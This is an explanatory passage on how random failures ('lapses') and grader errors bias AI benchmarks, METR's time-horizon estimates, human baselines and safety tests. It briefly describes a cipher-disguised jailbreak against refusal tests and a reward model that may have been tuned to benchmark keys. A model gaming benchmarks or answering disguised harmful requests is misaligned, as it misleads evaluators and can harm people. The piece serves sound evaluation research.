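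Researchers who apply item response theory to language models have mostly left such a parameter out. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits the four-parameter model to 12 language models' results on 41,871 items. It calls d the item's feasibility and estimates only ability for each language model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses two parameters, so its curves always rise to 100%. It found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, which suggests that a fit without d can represent a wrong answer key as a flat curve.

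### Using the upper limit to find wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used d to look for faults in seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items from them. Some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge or mathematics, and others test whether a model can pick the best of several replies to a user. Land and Bikel then removed items that could not help them find faults, such as those on which all the general-purpose models agreed, which left 19,164.

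They first estimated each model's ability, mostly from items that stronger models got right more often. Then they fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the curve with d at 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. A freely fitted d can miss errors, so they did not rely on it. For example, one item with a wrong key had a fitted d of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious.

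The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after comparing several strong models' assessments, and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear best answer had wrong keys. In one flagged item, the reply marked as better was that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Simply ranking items by how many of the ten most capable models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%, so most of the information comes from that disagreement.

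Lapses are very unlikely to produce this pattern. If ten strong models each lapse independently on 2% of items, the chance that at least half of them lapse on the same item is less than one in a million. However, Land and Bikel acknowledge that a misleading question can produce the same pattern as an error in the answer key, when weak models guess and strong ones converge on the same plausible wrong answer. They therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review. The method also needs many models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

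The audit matters for the lapse correction because unchecked wrong answer keys inflate the estimate of the lapse rate ℓ. The effect depends on the benchmark. The method flagged about 0.5% of the factual and mathematical items but 6.6% of the items that compare replies.

Wrong answer keys can also reverse a ranking, because some models match them more often than others do. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate replies, matched the suspect keys 78% of the time, while similar models matched them 38% of the time. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If the same difference held for every flagged item that compares replies, it would add about 2.6 points to the model's score on those benchmarks. That is more than the two-point gap in competence that lapses concealed in the first example.

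## How failures on short tasks change METR's time horizons

Lapses usually lower a benchmark score, but they can raise a time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes at a given success rate. The nonprofit evaluator METR publishes the best-known time horizons and estimates them with a curve that has no lapse rate. In March 2026, METR found that failures on tasks under 15 minutes had raised its estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by about three hours, to twelve. Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

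### A curve with two parameters

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The suite behind the March analysis has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and 30 hours. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times skilled contractors needed to complete them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the rest, METR relies on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

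METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The probability of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. As tasks get shorter, p approaches 100%, and as they get longer, it approaches 0. This is a psychometric function with both γ and λ fixed at 0. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives the horizon at any success rate:

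horizon at p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket equals 1 at 50%, so the 50% horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 2025 paper found 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

Because h and β determine every horizon, results at one end of the curve affect estimates at the other. METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations explains that if a model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon may fall because the curve becomes flatter. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 critique, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but in none at tasks of two to four hours. Failures on the longer tasks lowered the whole curve, giving a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

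The January note says a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had not adopted one, partly because the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

### A better record and a shorter horizon

In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry noted that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. To measure the effect, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. Although the new results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

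The reported horizons imply that β was about 0.6 in the original fit and about 0.95 after the replacement. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

| Task length | Original results | Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

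As in psychophysics, failures on easy tasks flatten a curve whose λ is fixed at 0. Lowering the horizon would also make those failures more probable, but it would make the many successes on longer tasks less probable. The flatter curve is lower for tasks shorter than about 5.5 hours and higher for longer ones. The 80% horizon is shorter than this and the 50% horizon is longer, so flattening reduces the 80% horizon and increases the 50% horizon. The failures on the easiest tasks had therefore raised METR's headline figure for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon, and made the model look more capable on the hardest tasks.

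Opus 4.6's 50% horizon moved unusually far. For a model of middling ability, the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% horizon, and they keep it in place when the slope changes. The suite has few tasks beyond Opus 4.6's horizon and none over 30 hours, so little prevented the long end of the curve from rising. When METR made the same replacement for other models, none of their 50% horizons fell substantially.

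A bias that affects only the strongest model also exaggerates recent progress. Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 would be a 2.4-fold increase, while a 9-hour horizon would be only a 1.8-fold increase.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, by contrast, the penalty had tended to shorten the 50% horizon.

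The nine-hour figure is based on the assumption that Opus 4.6 never fails a task under 15 minutes, so it is not a corrected estimate. A correction for lapses would keep those failures in the data and add a parameter to account for them.

### The reliability ceiling

METR also tried a curve with a small lapse rate. It multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995 so that predicted success never exceeds 99.5%, a limit it called a reliability ceiling. This corresponds to λ = 0.005 in the psychometric function. METR based the value on research into how often people fail trivial tasks, but did not choose it carefully.

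Suppose the logistic curve predicts a 0.999 probability of success and the model fails. Without the ceiling, the failure has a probability of 0.001 and a log probability of −6.9. With the ceiling, the predicted probability of success is 0.995 × 0.999, or 0.994, so the failure has a probability of 0.006 and a log probability of −5.1.

A ceiling of 99.5% helps less when failures are common. METR gives the example of a model that achieves only 90% on a group of tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%. Flattening the curve to predict 90% for these tasks raises the log-likelihood by 0.37 per attempt without the ceiling and by 0.19 with it, so the ceiling removes only about half the gain. A lapse rate of 0.5% can account for only a twentieth of the failures in this group.

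Opus 4.6's results follow this pattern. METR's figures imply that the ceiling lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 11.2 and raised its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77. If Opus 4.6 had failed short tasks only through lapses, at a rate of 0.5%, the ceiling should have changed the horizons about as much as the replacement did. It didn't, so either the lapse rate was higher or some short tasks were hard for the model.

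There is good evidence that some short tasks are hard for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models and let difficulty vary freely with task length. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so many two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for a model as half-hour ones. Much of that range lies below METR's 15-minute cutoff. METR found that leaving out the 66 very short tasks in the SWAA set changed the horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the most influential failures were on tasks that take people minutes, not seconds.

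Failures also recur on particular tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probability for every task. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Neither result is specific to short tasks, but METR publishes its raw data, so an analyst could check how many of the failures on tasks under 15 minutes recur.

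Failures on short tasks distort the 50% horizon whether or not they are lapses. A task that takes people five minutes but that the model fails every time also flattens the curve. Evaluators have to show that a failure was a lapse before discarding it as noise, but they can justify using a different curve by its fit alone.

### Other curves

METR tried about ten alternatives to its standard fit, and they reduce the influence of short-task failures in different ways. One estimates a single slope for all models, so that failures by one model cannot flatten its curve alone. Another replaces the logistic function with the Cauchy function

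f(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π

where x is β(log h − log t). This function approaches 100% much more slowly. Where the logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, the Cauchy curve with the same h and β predicts 4.6%. METR also fitted some curves by least squares, which limits the penalty for any failure to 1, and used methods that assume no particular formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

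One alternative combines the reliability ceiling with a correlation between attempts at the same task. It allows each task's success probability to vary around the curve, so repeated failures on one task count as only partly independent evidence.

The table gives Opus 4.6's horizons under four of the fits. All except the 12-hour horizon are calculated from other horizons and percentage changes that METR reports.

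| Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Logistic curve with 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours |

Across the methods METR considers reasonable, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Other models were mostly less sensitive to the choice of method than Opus 4.6.

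To compare the fits, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the model's success on the family it had left out. The logistic curve with a shared slope, which reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 30%, had the lowest error on both measures METR used. The standard curve, the curve with the ceiling, the Weibull curve and one of the formula-free methods all did about equally well, so these tests give no reason to prefer a lapse rate of 0.5% to none.

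Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's standard fit, beating it on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Their own curves, which also allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, did better still on all 12. Most of this further gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match the shared-slope curves. They did not include an upper limit below 100%, so their comparison does not test whether a lapse rate would improve the predictions further.

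### Task selection and task lengths

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve. To compute confidence intervals, it randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes both the 9 hours from the replacement experiment and the 8.4 hours from the shared slope.

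A handful of tasks can affect the time horizon more than all the short-task failures. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop comes from research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how few tasks determine the result.

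Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

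METR also tried simulation-extrapolation. It added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed as the errors grew, and extended the trend back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under the standard curve by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The result is very uncertain, because adding errors of the size already in the data sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR thinks the true correction for leading models could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

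The corrections for curve shape and noisy lengths overlap. After the adjustment for noise, the four fits in the table give 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than before. Errors in task length flatten the curve just as short-task failures do, since a hard task whose recorded length is too short looks like an easy task that the model failed. Subtracting 30% for the shape of the curve and then another 36% for noise would therefore overcorrect.

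The growth trend is less sensitive to changes in the analysis than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human completion times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but short-task failures don't have this uniform effect, because they substantially changed only the newest model's horizon.

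By spring 2026, the suite was too easy for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should make the 50% horizon less sensitive to failures on short ones, at least until models can do most of the new tasks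 too. They help less with the 80% horizon, which would still be too short if the curve is too flat.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

As METR's January note points out, some work is worth handing to an AI system only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. For such work, a horizon at a high success rate would be more useful than one at 50%. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the 99% horizon has little meaning. For Opus 4.6, it is about 19 seconds on the original curve and over four minutes, 13 times as long, on the curve fitted after METR replaced the short-task failures. The 50% horizons of the same two curves differ by only a quarter.

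A lapse rate would affect a 99% time horizon even more. If lapses cap the success rate at 99.5%, the model still has a 99% horizon, but it is shorter than the same logistic curve would give without the cap. If the lapse rate λ is above 1%, the curve never reaches 99% and the model has no 99% horizon, however well it does on long tasks. Graham and colleagues' repeated sampling of short questions implies rough upper limits on the lapse probability of 0.3% to 1.7%, a range that includes this 1% threshold.

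METR estimated in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite had. With 300 tasks, a model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing them all. Repeating a smaller set of tasks is no substitute, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and a small set might not include the kind of task that the model fails.

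The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in almost a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same pace. That is plausible if models fail short tasks for the same reasons as long ones, but if lapses cause the failures on short tasks, the 99% horizon could stay at zero while the 50% horizon doubles several times, then rise abruptly once the lapse rate falls below 1%.

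## How lapses differ between humans and models

METR based the 99.5% ceiling in one of its time-horizon fits on how often people fail trivial tasks. Evaluators also compare models with people by giving both the same test. These comparisons are fair only if evaluators count failures by the same rule for both, but many studies discard people's failures and count similar ones by models.

### How often people fail trivial tasks

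METR cites research on human reliability that suggests people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. Human reliability analysis is a branch of engineering that estimates how often plant and machine operators make mistakes. Hyatt describes a simple model that multiplies five numbers to get the probability of an operator error. The worked example, for a typical process plant, is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. That matches the failure rate implied by METR's ceiling, but nothing shows that METR took its figure from this example.

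Such figures are planning estimates rather than counts of lapses. *Human Error Probabilities*, a chapter in a reliability textbook, calls its rates "broad guidelines" and says that the true rate depends on surroundings, training and stress. Measured rates are higher for simple but nontrivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code. People usually make errors in 1% to 5% of these actions. In laboratory experiments with about a thousand people, 51% of the spreadsheets they built contained errors, although most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

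METR's own staff also failed more often than 1 in 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that they failed 13 of 249 attempts (5.2%) at software questions that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

The rate was probably even higher before METR filtered the questions. METR started with 71 and dropped the five that more than one person had failed. If staff attempted those five as often as the others, three or four times each, the rate on all 71 was at least 8.5%. Because no remaining question has more than one failure, the data cannot show whether people tend to fail the same questions. Some of the 13 failures may be disagreements about the right answer rather than lapses.

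On other short tasks, people fail far too often for lapses to be the main cause. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2025) reports that people succeed on about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, which take a median of about 112 seconds.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) shows how specific such errors can be. In the study, 142 people and 46 language models completed short descriptions of everyday events. People were right 71% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time. In a follow-up with new wordings, coffee stands on a table and someone turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When stew replaced the coffee in the description, fewer than 1% chose colder.

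Studdiford and Lupyan also asked a second group of 70 people some of the questions twice. People who got a question wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong the second time. People's errors on easy questions therefore depend on the question, as most of the models' errors do, so an evaluator cannot assume that a careless-looking human error is a lapse.

### Five differences

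People lapse because they blink, get tired or bored, or are interrupted, whereas a model's random failures come from sampling or from faults in the serving system or parser. Faults outside the model are often easier to trace than human lapses, because a dropped connection usually leaves a log entry and the evaluator can repeat the attempt. Boredom leaves no such record, and although METR recorded its testers' screens and audio, it describes some of them as giving up "for unclear reasons".

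People's fatigue also carries over from one trial to the next. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for having people judge digitally altered images, places all six of its attention checks in the first three quarters of the session to avoid excluding people for fatigue, so it doesn't measure lapses in the last quarter. A model retains nothing from previous conversations when it starts a new one, so only something outside it, such as a faulty server, can link its failures across conversations. Within one long task, its earlier mistakes remain in its input and can lead to more.

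Asking the same question repeatedly is a better test for lapses in models than in people, because a model in a fresh conversation cannot remember its earlier answers. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants may have remembered their first answers, which would make their errors look more consistent than they were.

Incentives affect both humans and models. In the experiment by Chidharom and colleagues, people's wrong key presses fell by more than half when money was at stake. Models receive no pay, but instructions that describe a reward or penalty can change their answers, though no instruction can prevent a serving fault. Opus 5 went from rejecting half of Yang and Wang's impossible disks to rejecting all of them when the instructions set a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, told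 models not to refuse and to make their best guess, because some gave up on difficult photos. In a pilot test, asking for a best guess made no significant difference to performance.

A person who presses the wrong key often notices at once, but the test may not allow a correction. METR's staff could retry fill-in questions until they got them right, but had only one attempt at each multiple-choice question, to prevent random guessing. A slip on a multiple-choice question therefore counted as a failure even if the person noticed it immediately. People are less likely to notice an error that comes from a false belief, and some of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants defended their wrong answers.

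Models can also correct themselves while working, and newer ones seem to do it more often. METR sorted samples of failed attempts by cause and found that in 12 of 31 failures GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. A model cannot correct an error that occurs after it has finished, such as a parser picking the wrong number from its reply.

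Finally, a single cause can make many samples from a model lapse at once, which is less likely with separate people. *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions in which a rule conflicts with a goal, collected decisions from seven people on each scenario. If each person lapsed independently on 10% of scenarios, four or more would lapse on the same scenario only 0.3% of the time, so a majority vote would remove nearly all the lapses. If an evaluator instead drew seven samples from a model at once for each scenario, and a serving fault ruined every reply for a tenth of the test, all seven samples would fail on the same 10% of scenarios and a majority vote would not remove these lapses.

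People can share a cause too, for example if they misread the same ambiguous instruction or consult the same chatbot.

### Inattentive people in human baselines

Researchers who compare models with people usually recruit participants online and include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. The share of participants who fail these checks varies greatly between studies.

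*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a pre-qualified pool of people experienced in testing AI. *Hey, guess what* (2026), which compares people's and models' judgements of what is typical, gave each participant six checks among about 30 questions. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), in which people assigned tasks to a human or an AI, tracked mouse movements and whether participants left the browser window. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) flagged anyone who copied text during screening, as a sign of possible AI use.

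| Study | Grounds for removal | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Failed attention checks | 0.9% (4 of 424) |
| *Hey, guess what* | Failed attention checks | 2.6% (9 of 341) |
| *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* | Failed quality control | 31% (107 of 344) |
| *Whose Assessment of Distress?* | Copied text during screening | 38% |

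These figures are shares of people, not lapse rates, and they depend on who takes part and how strict the checks are. Copying text does not prove someone used AI. But if many participants used it, the human baseline would partly measure chatbot performance, and participants' errors would no longer be independent. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate group of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to the models' and found no evidence of one.

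Excluding people who fail attention checks removes lapses only if the lapses are concentrated in a few people. Suppose each participant gets three checks, a lapse always fails a check, and one failure means exclusion. If 10% of participants ignore every question and the rest never lapse, exclusion removes all the lapses. If instead every participant lapses on 10% of questions, exclusion removes about 27% of participants, and those who remain still lapse on 10% of questions.

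*SCOOTER* uses a more lenient rule, which has a similar limit. It tells participants about its six checks in advance and removes anyone who fails at least two. On the same assumptions, this would catch 89% of people who lapse on half the items, but only 11% of those who lapse on a tenth. Human baselines with attention checks therefore still contain most ordinary lapses, although they exclude most people who barely try.

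The comparison is unfair when researchers treat humans and models differently. *GAIN* discards every response from a worker who failed the checks, so that the rest "reflects deliberate decision-making rather than random noise". Zhang and colleagues count a model's unreadable answers as wrong. They had only three such answers in their main study, so the choice hardly mattered. It would matter much more in earlier studies, where parsers failed to read over half of some models' replies.

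### METR's human testers

METR sets its task lengths using only the times of people who succeeded. For tasks of a minute or more, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports 286 successes in 454 attempts, or 63%. Elsewhere it gives 558 attempts, which would make the rate 51%.

METR fitted a curve to its human testers' results, as it does for models, and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. It had expected about eight hours, because it paid testers for up to eight hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that models overtook the testers within months, but METR considers the human figure artificially low and not directly comparable with the models' horizons.

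METR's main argument for leaving out failed attempts is that many had causes that do not apply to models. Some testers lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Testers earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast, so someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on to the next one. A practical reason to leave out failed attempts is that a person who quits after 20 minutes has not shown how long the task takes.

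Ho concludes that models' unreliability on longer tasks is still an important limit on automation, even though the human testers' success rate also fell, from about 100% on four-second tasks to about 50% on one-hour tasks. This drop may make it seem unfair to demand high reliability only from models, but Ho finds METR's reasons for discounting the human failures persuasive.

Models, like humans, sometimes give up on tasks, which is one reason not to filter out abandoned attempts. METR found that premature abandonment caused 8 of the 31 GPT-4 failures and 16 of the 32 o1 failures it examined, and it counted these against the models. If an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts and half its failures are abandoned attempts, leaving those out would raise its measured success rate to 57%.

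METR cleans up the models' results by a narrower rule than it uses for people's. To remove faults outside the model, it adjusts the agent software to fix "spurious failures", restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and looks for a provider that serves open models correctly. For people, METR left out every failed attempt when setting task lengths, including those in which a tester with the right skills tried hard and got the answer wrong.

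METR says that a "substantial fraction" of the human failures were irrelevant to models, but gives no count. Of the 454 human attempts, 168 failed. The human success rate is 63% if all of those failures are included, 77% if half are excluded, and 100% if all are excluded. METR could narrow this range by sorting the recordings of failed human attempts into the same categories it used for GPT-4 and o1.

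Filtering out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people would need 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours to finish a task, and anyone who has not finished after three hours gives up. The geometric mean of all four times is 2.8 hours, but the geometric mean of the two successful times is 1.4 hours. A model that completes the task is then credited with a 1.4-hour task instead of a 2.8-hour one. METR acknowledges that its task lengths would increase if it treated a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis confirmed that counting failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons.

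Leaving out human failures therefore makes models look worse relative to people, because it shortens the models' time horizons and hides how often people fail the same tasks.

### Which failures to count

The fair rule for handling lapses depends on the purpose of comparing humans with models. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it by the cause of each failure, in the same way for people and models.

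| Purpose | People's failures | Models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring task length in human time | Leave out people without the required skills, and treat the time before quitting as a lower limit on task length | Do not affect task length |
| Comparing ability | Repeat attempts that an interruption or a badly designed pay scheme ended, and count the rest | Repeat attempts that an outage or faulty test software ended, and count the rest |
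| Choosing who should do a job | Count every failure that would also happen at work | Count every failure that would also happen in the product |

METR is right to focus on skilled people, because it uses their times to measure task length, not to compare people with models. A tester who does not know the programming language reveals little about how long the task takes someone who does. But METR should not ignore the time skilled people spent before giving up.

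In a comparison of ability, the evaluator should choose the human group in advance, for example security engineers with five years' experience. Removing people for lack of expertise only after they fail pushes the human score towards 100%. Giving up is harder to classify, so it is best to prevent it by paying people enough to continue and giving models enough time and clear instructions to keep working. If a person or a model still quits, the attempt should count as a failure.

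An employer choosing between a person and a model should count errors caused by boredom and interruptions, because these also happen at work, and errors caused by faults in serving the model, if customers would encounter them too. The people tested should get the job's normal pay and training, and both they and the model should get the checks and second attempts that the job allows. An error that a colleague or a test program would catch does less harm than one that reaches a customer.

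METR's published human results suit only the first of these purposes. A model's time horizon does not show whether the model is more or less reliable than a person on tasks of that length. That comparison would require the success rate of properly paid people with the right skills.

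## How lapses change safety measurements

Lapses make a good model look worse on a benchmark, but in a safety test they can make a model look either safer or more dangerous. A safety test counts how often a model does one particular thing, such as completing part of a cyberattack or breaking a rule, and the direction of the bias depends on whether the evaluator counts an off-task response as doing that thing. The bias matters most when the behaviour is rare, because lapses and grading errors can then outnumber the real cases.

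### How the scoring rule sets the direction

Let R be the rate of the behaviour when the model does not lapse, ℓ the lapse probability, and k the chance that a lapsed response counts as the behaviour. The reported rate is (1 − ℓ)R + ℓk, the same formula as for a benchmark score, so lapses change it by

ℓ(k − R)

Lapses raise the reported rate if k is above R and lower it if k is below R. The table shows four imaginary tests of models that lapse on 2% of attempts.

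| What the test counts | k | Rate without lapses | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks completed | 0 | 60% | 58.8% |
| Harmful requests that get a harmful reply | 0 | 5% | 4.9% |
| Harmful requests that do not get a clear refusal | 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| Replies that break a rule the model should always follow | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In the first row, lapses count as inability, so the test slightly understates the risk. In the last row, every lapse counts as a violation, so a model that breaks the rule once in 200 replies appears to break it five times as often. Its reported violation rate cannot fall below 2%, however well it follows the rule. The reported rate may be the right figure for someone whose software fails whenever a reply is unusable, but it greatly overstates how often the model disobeys.

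Lapses cause a larger understatement of dangerous capability when a task has many steps. If each step carries a 2% chance of a lapse that ruins the attempt, 36% of 50-step attempts will have no lapse. A model that could otherwise do the whole task every time would fail almost two thirds of its attempts. A malicious user who made five independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. If the user's software could detect a failed step and repeat it, the model would need 51 steps on average instead of 50. A single-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

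Faults outside the model can have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic links the teams' significant operational problems to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model's ability. Better software might raise the scores without any change in the model, but it would not remove the pervasive errors of judgement Anthropic also found, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

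Refusal tests can hide a larger bias, because a grader that looks only for harmful content will pass an empty reply, endless repetition or an answer to some other question. Suppose an attacker disguises harmful requests in a cipher, and a weak model answers 40% of them with nonsense. If it gives harmful replies to half of the requests it can decode, its measured rate of harmful replies is 30%. A later version that decodes every request and is no more willing to help would have a rate of 50%, and its developer might wrongly conclude that its safety training had got worse. The nonsense replies bias the result in the same way as lapses, although they are not lapses themselves because they depend on the cipher. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting refusals, harmful replies and unusable replies separately.

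### Errors by the grader

Safety evaluators often use a language model to grade replies, since people cannot read them all. The grader makes errors of its own. Let π be the true share of harmful replies, f the share of harmless replies that the grader wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful replies that it misses. Flags come from two sources: harmless replies contribute f(1 − π) and harmful ones contribute (1 − m)π. The reported rate p is their sum,

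p = f + (1 − f − m)π

This is the psychometric function again, with f as the guess rate, m as the lapse rate and the true rate π in place of F. If f and m are both 2%, the grader reports the following rates.

| True rate of harmful replies | Reported rate | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 84% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 98% |

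A grader that is right 98% of the time is accurate enough for measuring common behaviour but nearly useless for rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of responses, the reported rate is about 21 times the true rate, and about 19 of every 20 flags are false alarms.

Solving the equation for π gives the correction:

π = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

With a reported rate of 2.096%, this is 0.096% divided by 0.96, or 0.1%. If the grader never missed a harmful reply, m would be 0 and the correction would be Abbott's formula. Statisticians call the general version the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders, estimating their error rates from a calibration set of replies with known labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation. *Robust LLM Evaluation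 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in terms of failure rates and notes that it assumes the grader flags real failures more often than successes.

For rare behaviour, the correction requires a very precise estimate of f. If the evaluator believed f was 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%. If they believed it was 2.5%, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the true rate, would require people to label about 78,000 harmless replies.

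Having people check the replies that the grader flags takes much less work. In 10,000 replies with a true rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag about 210, and reviewers would find about ten of those harmful. This removes the false alarms, but harmful replies that the grader missed would still go uncounted.

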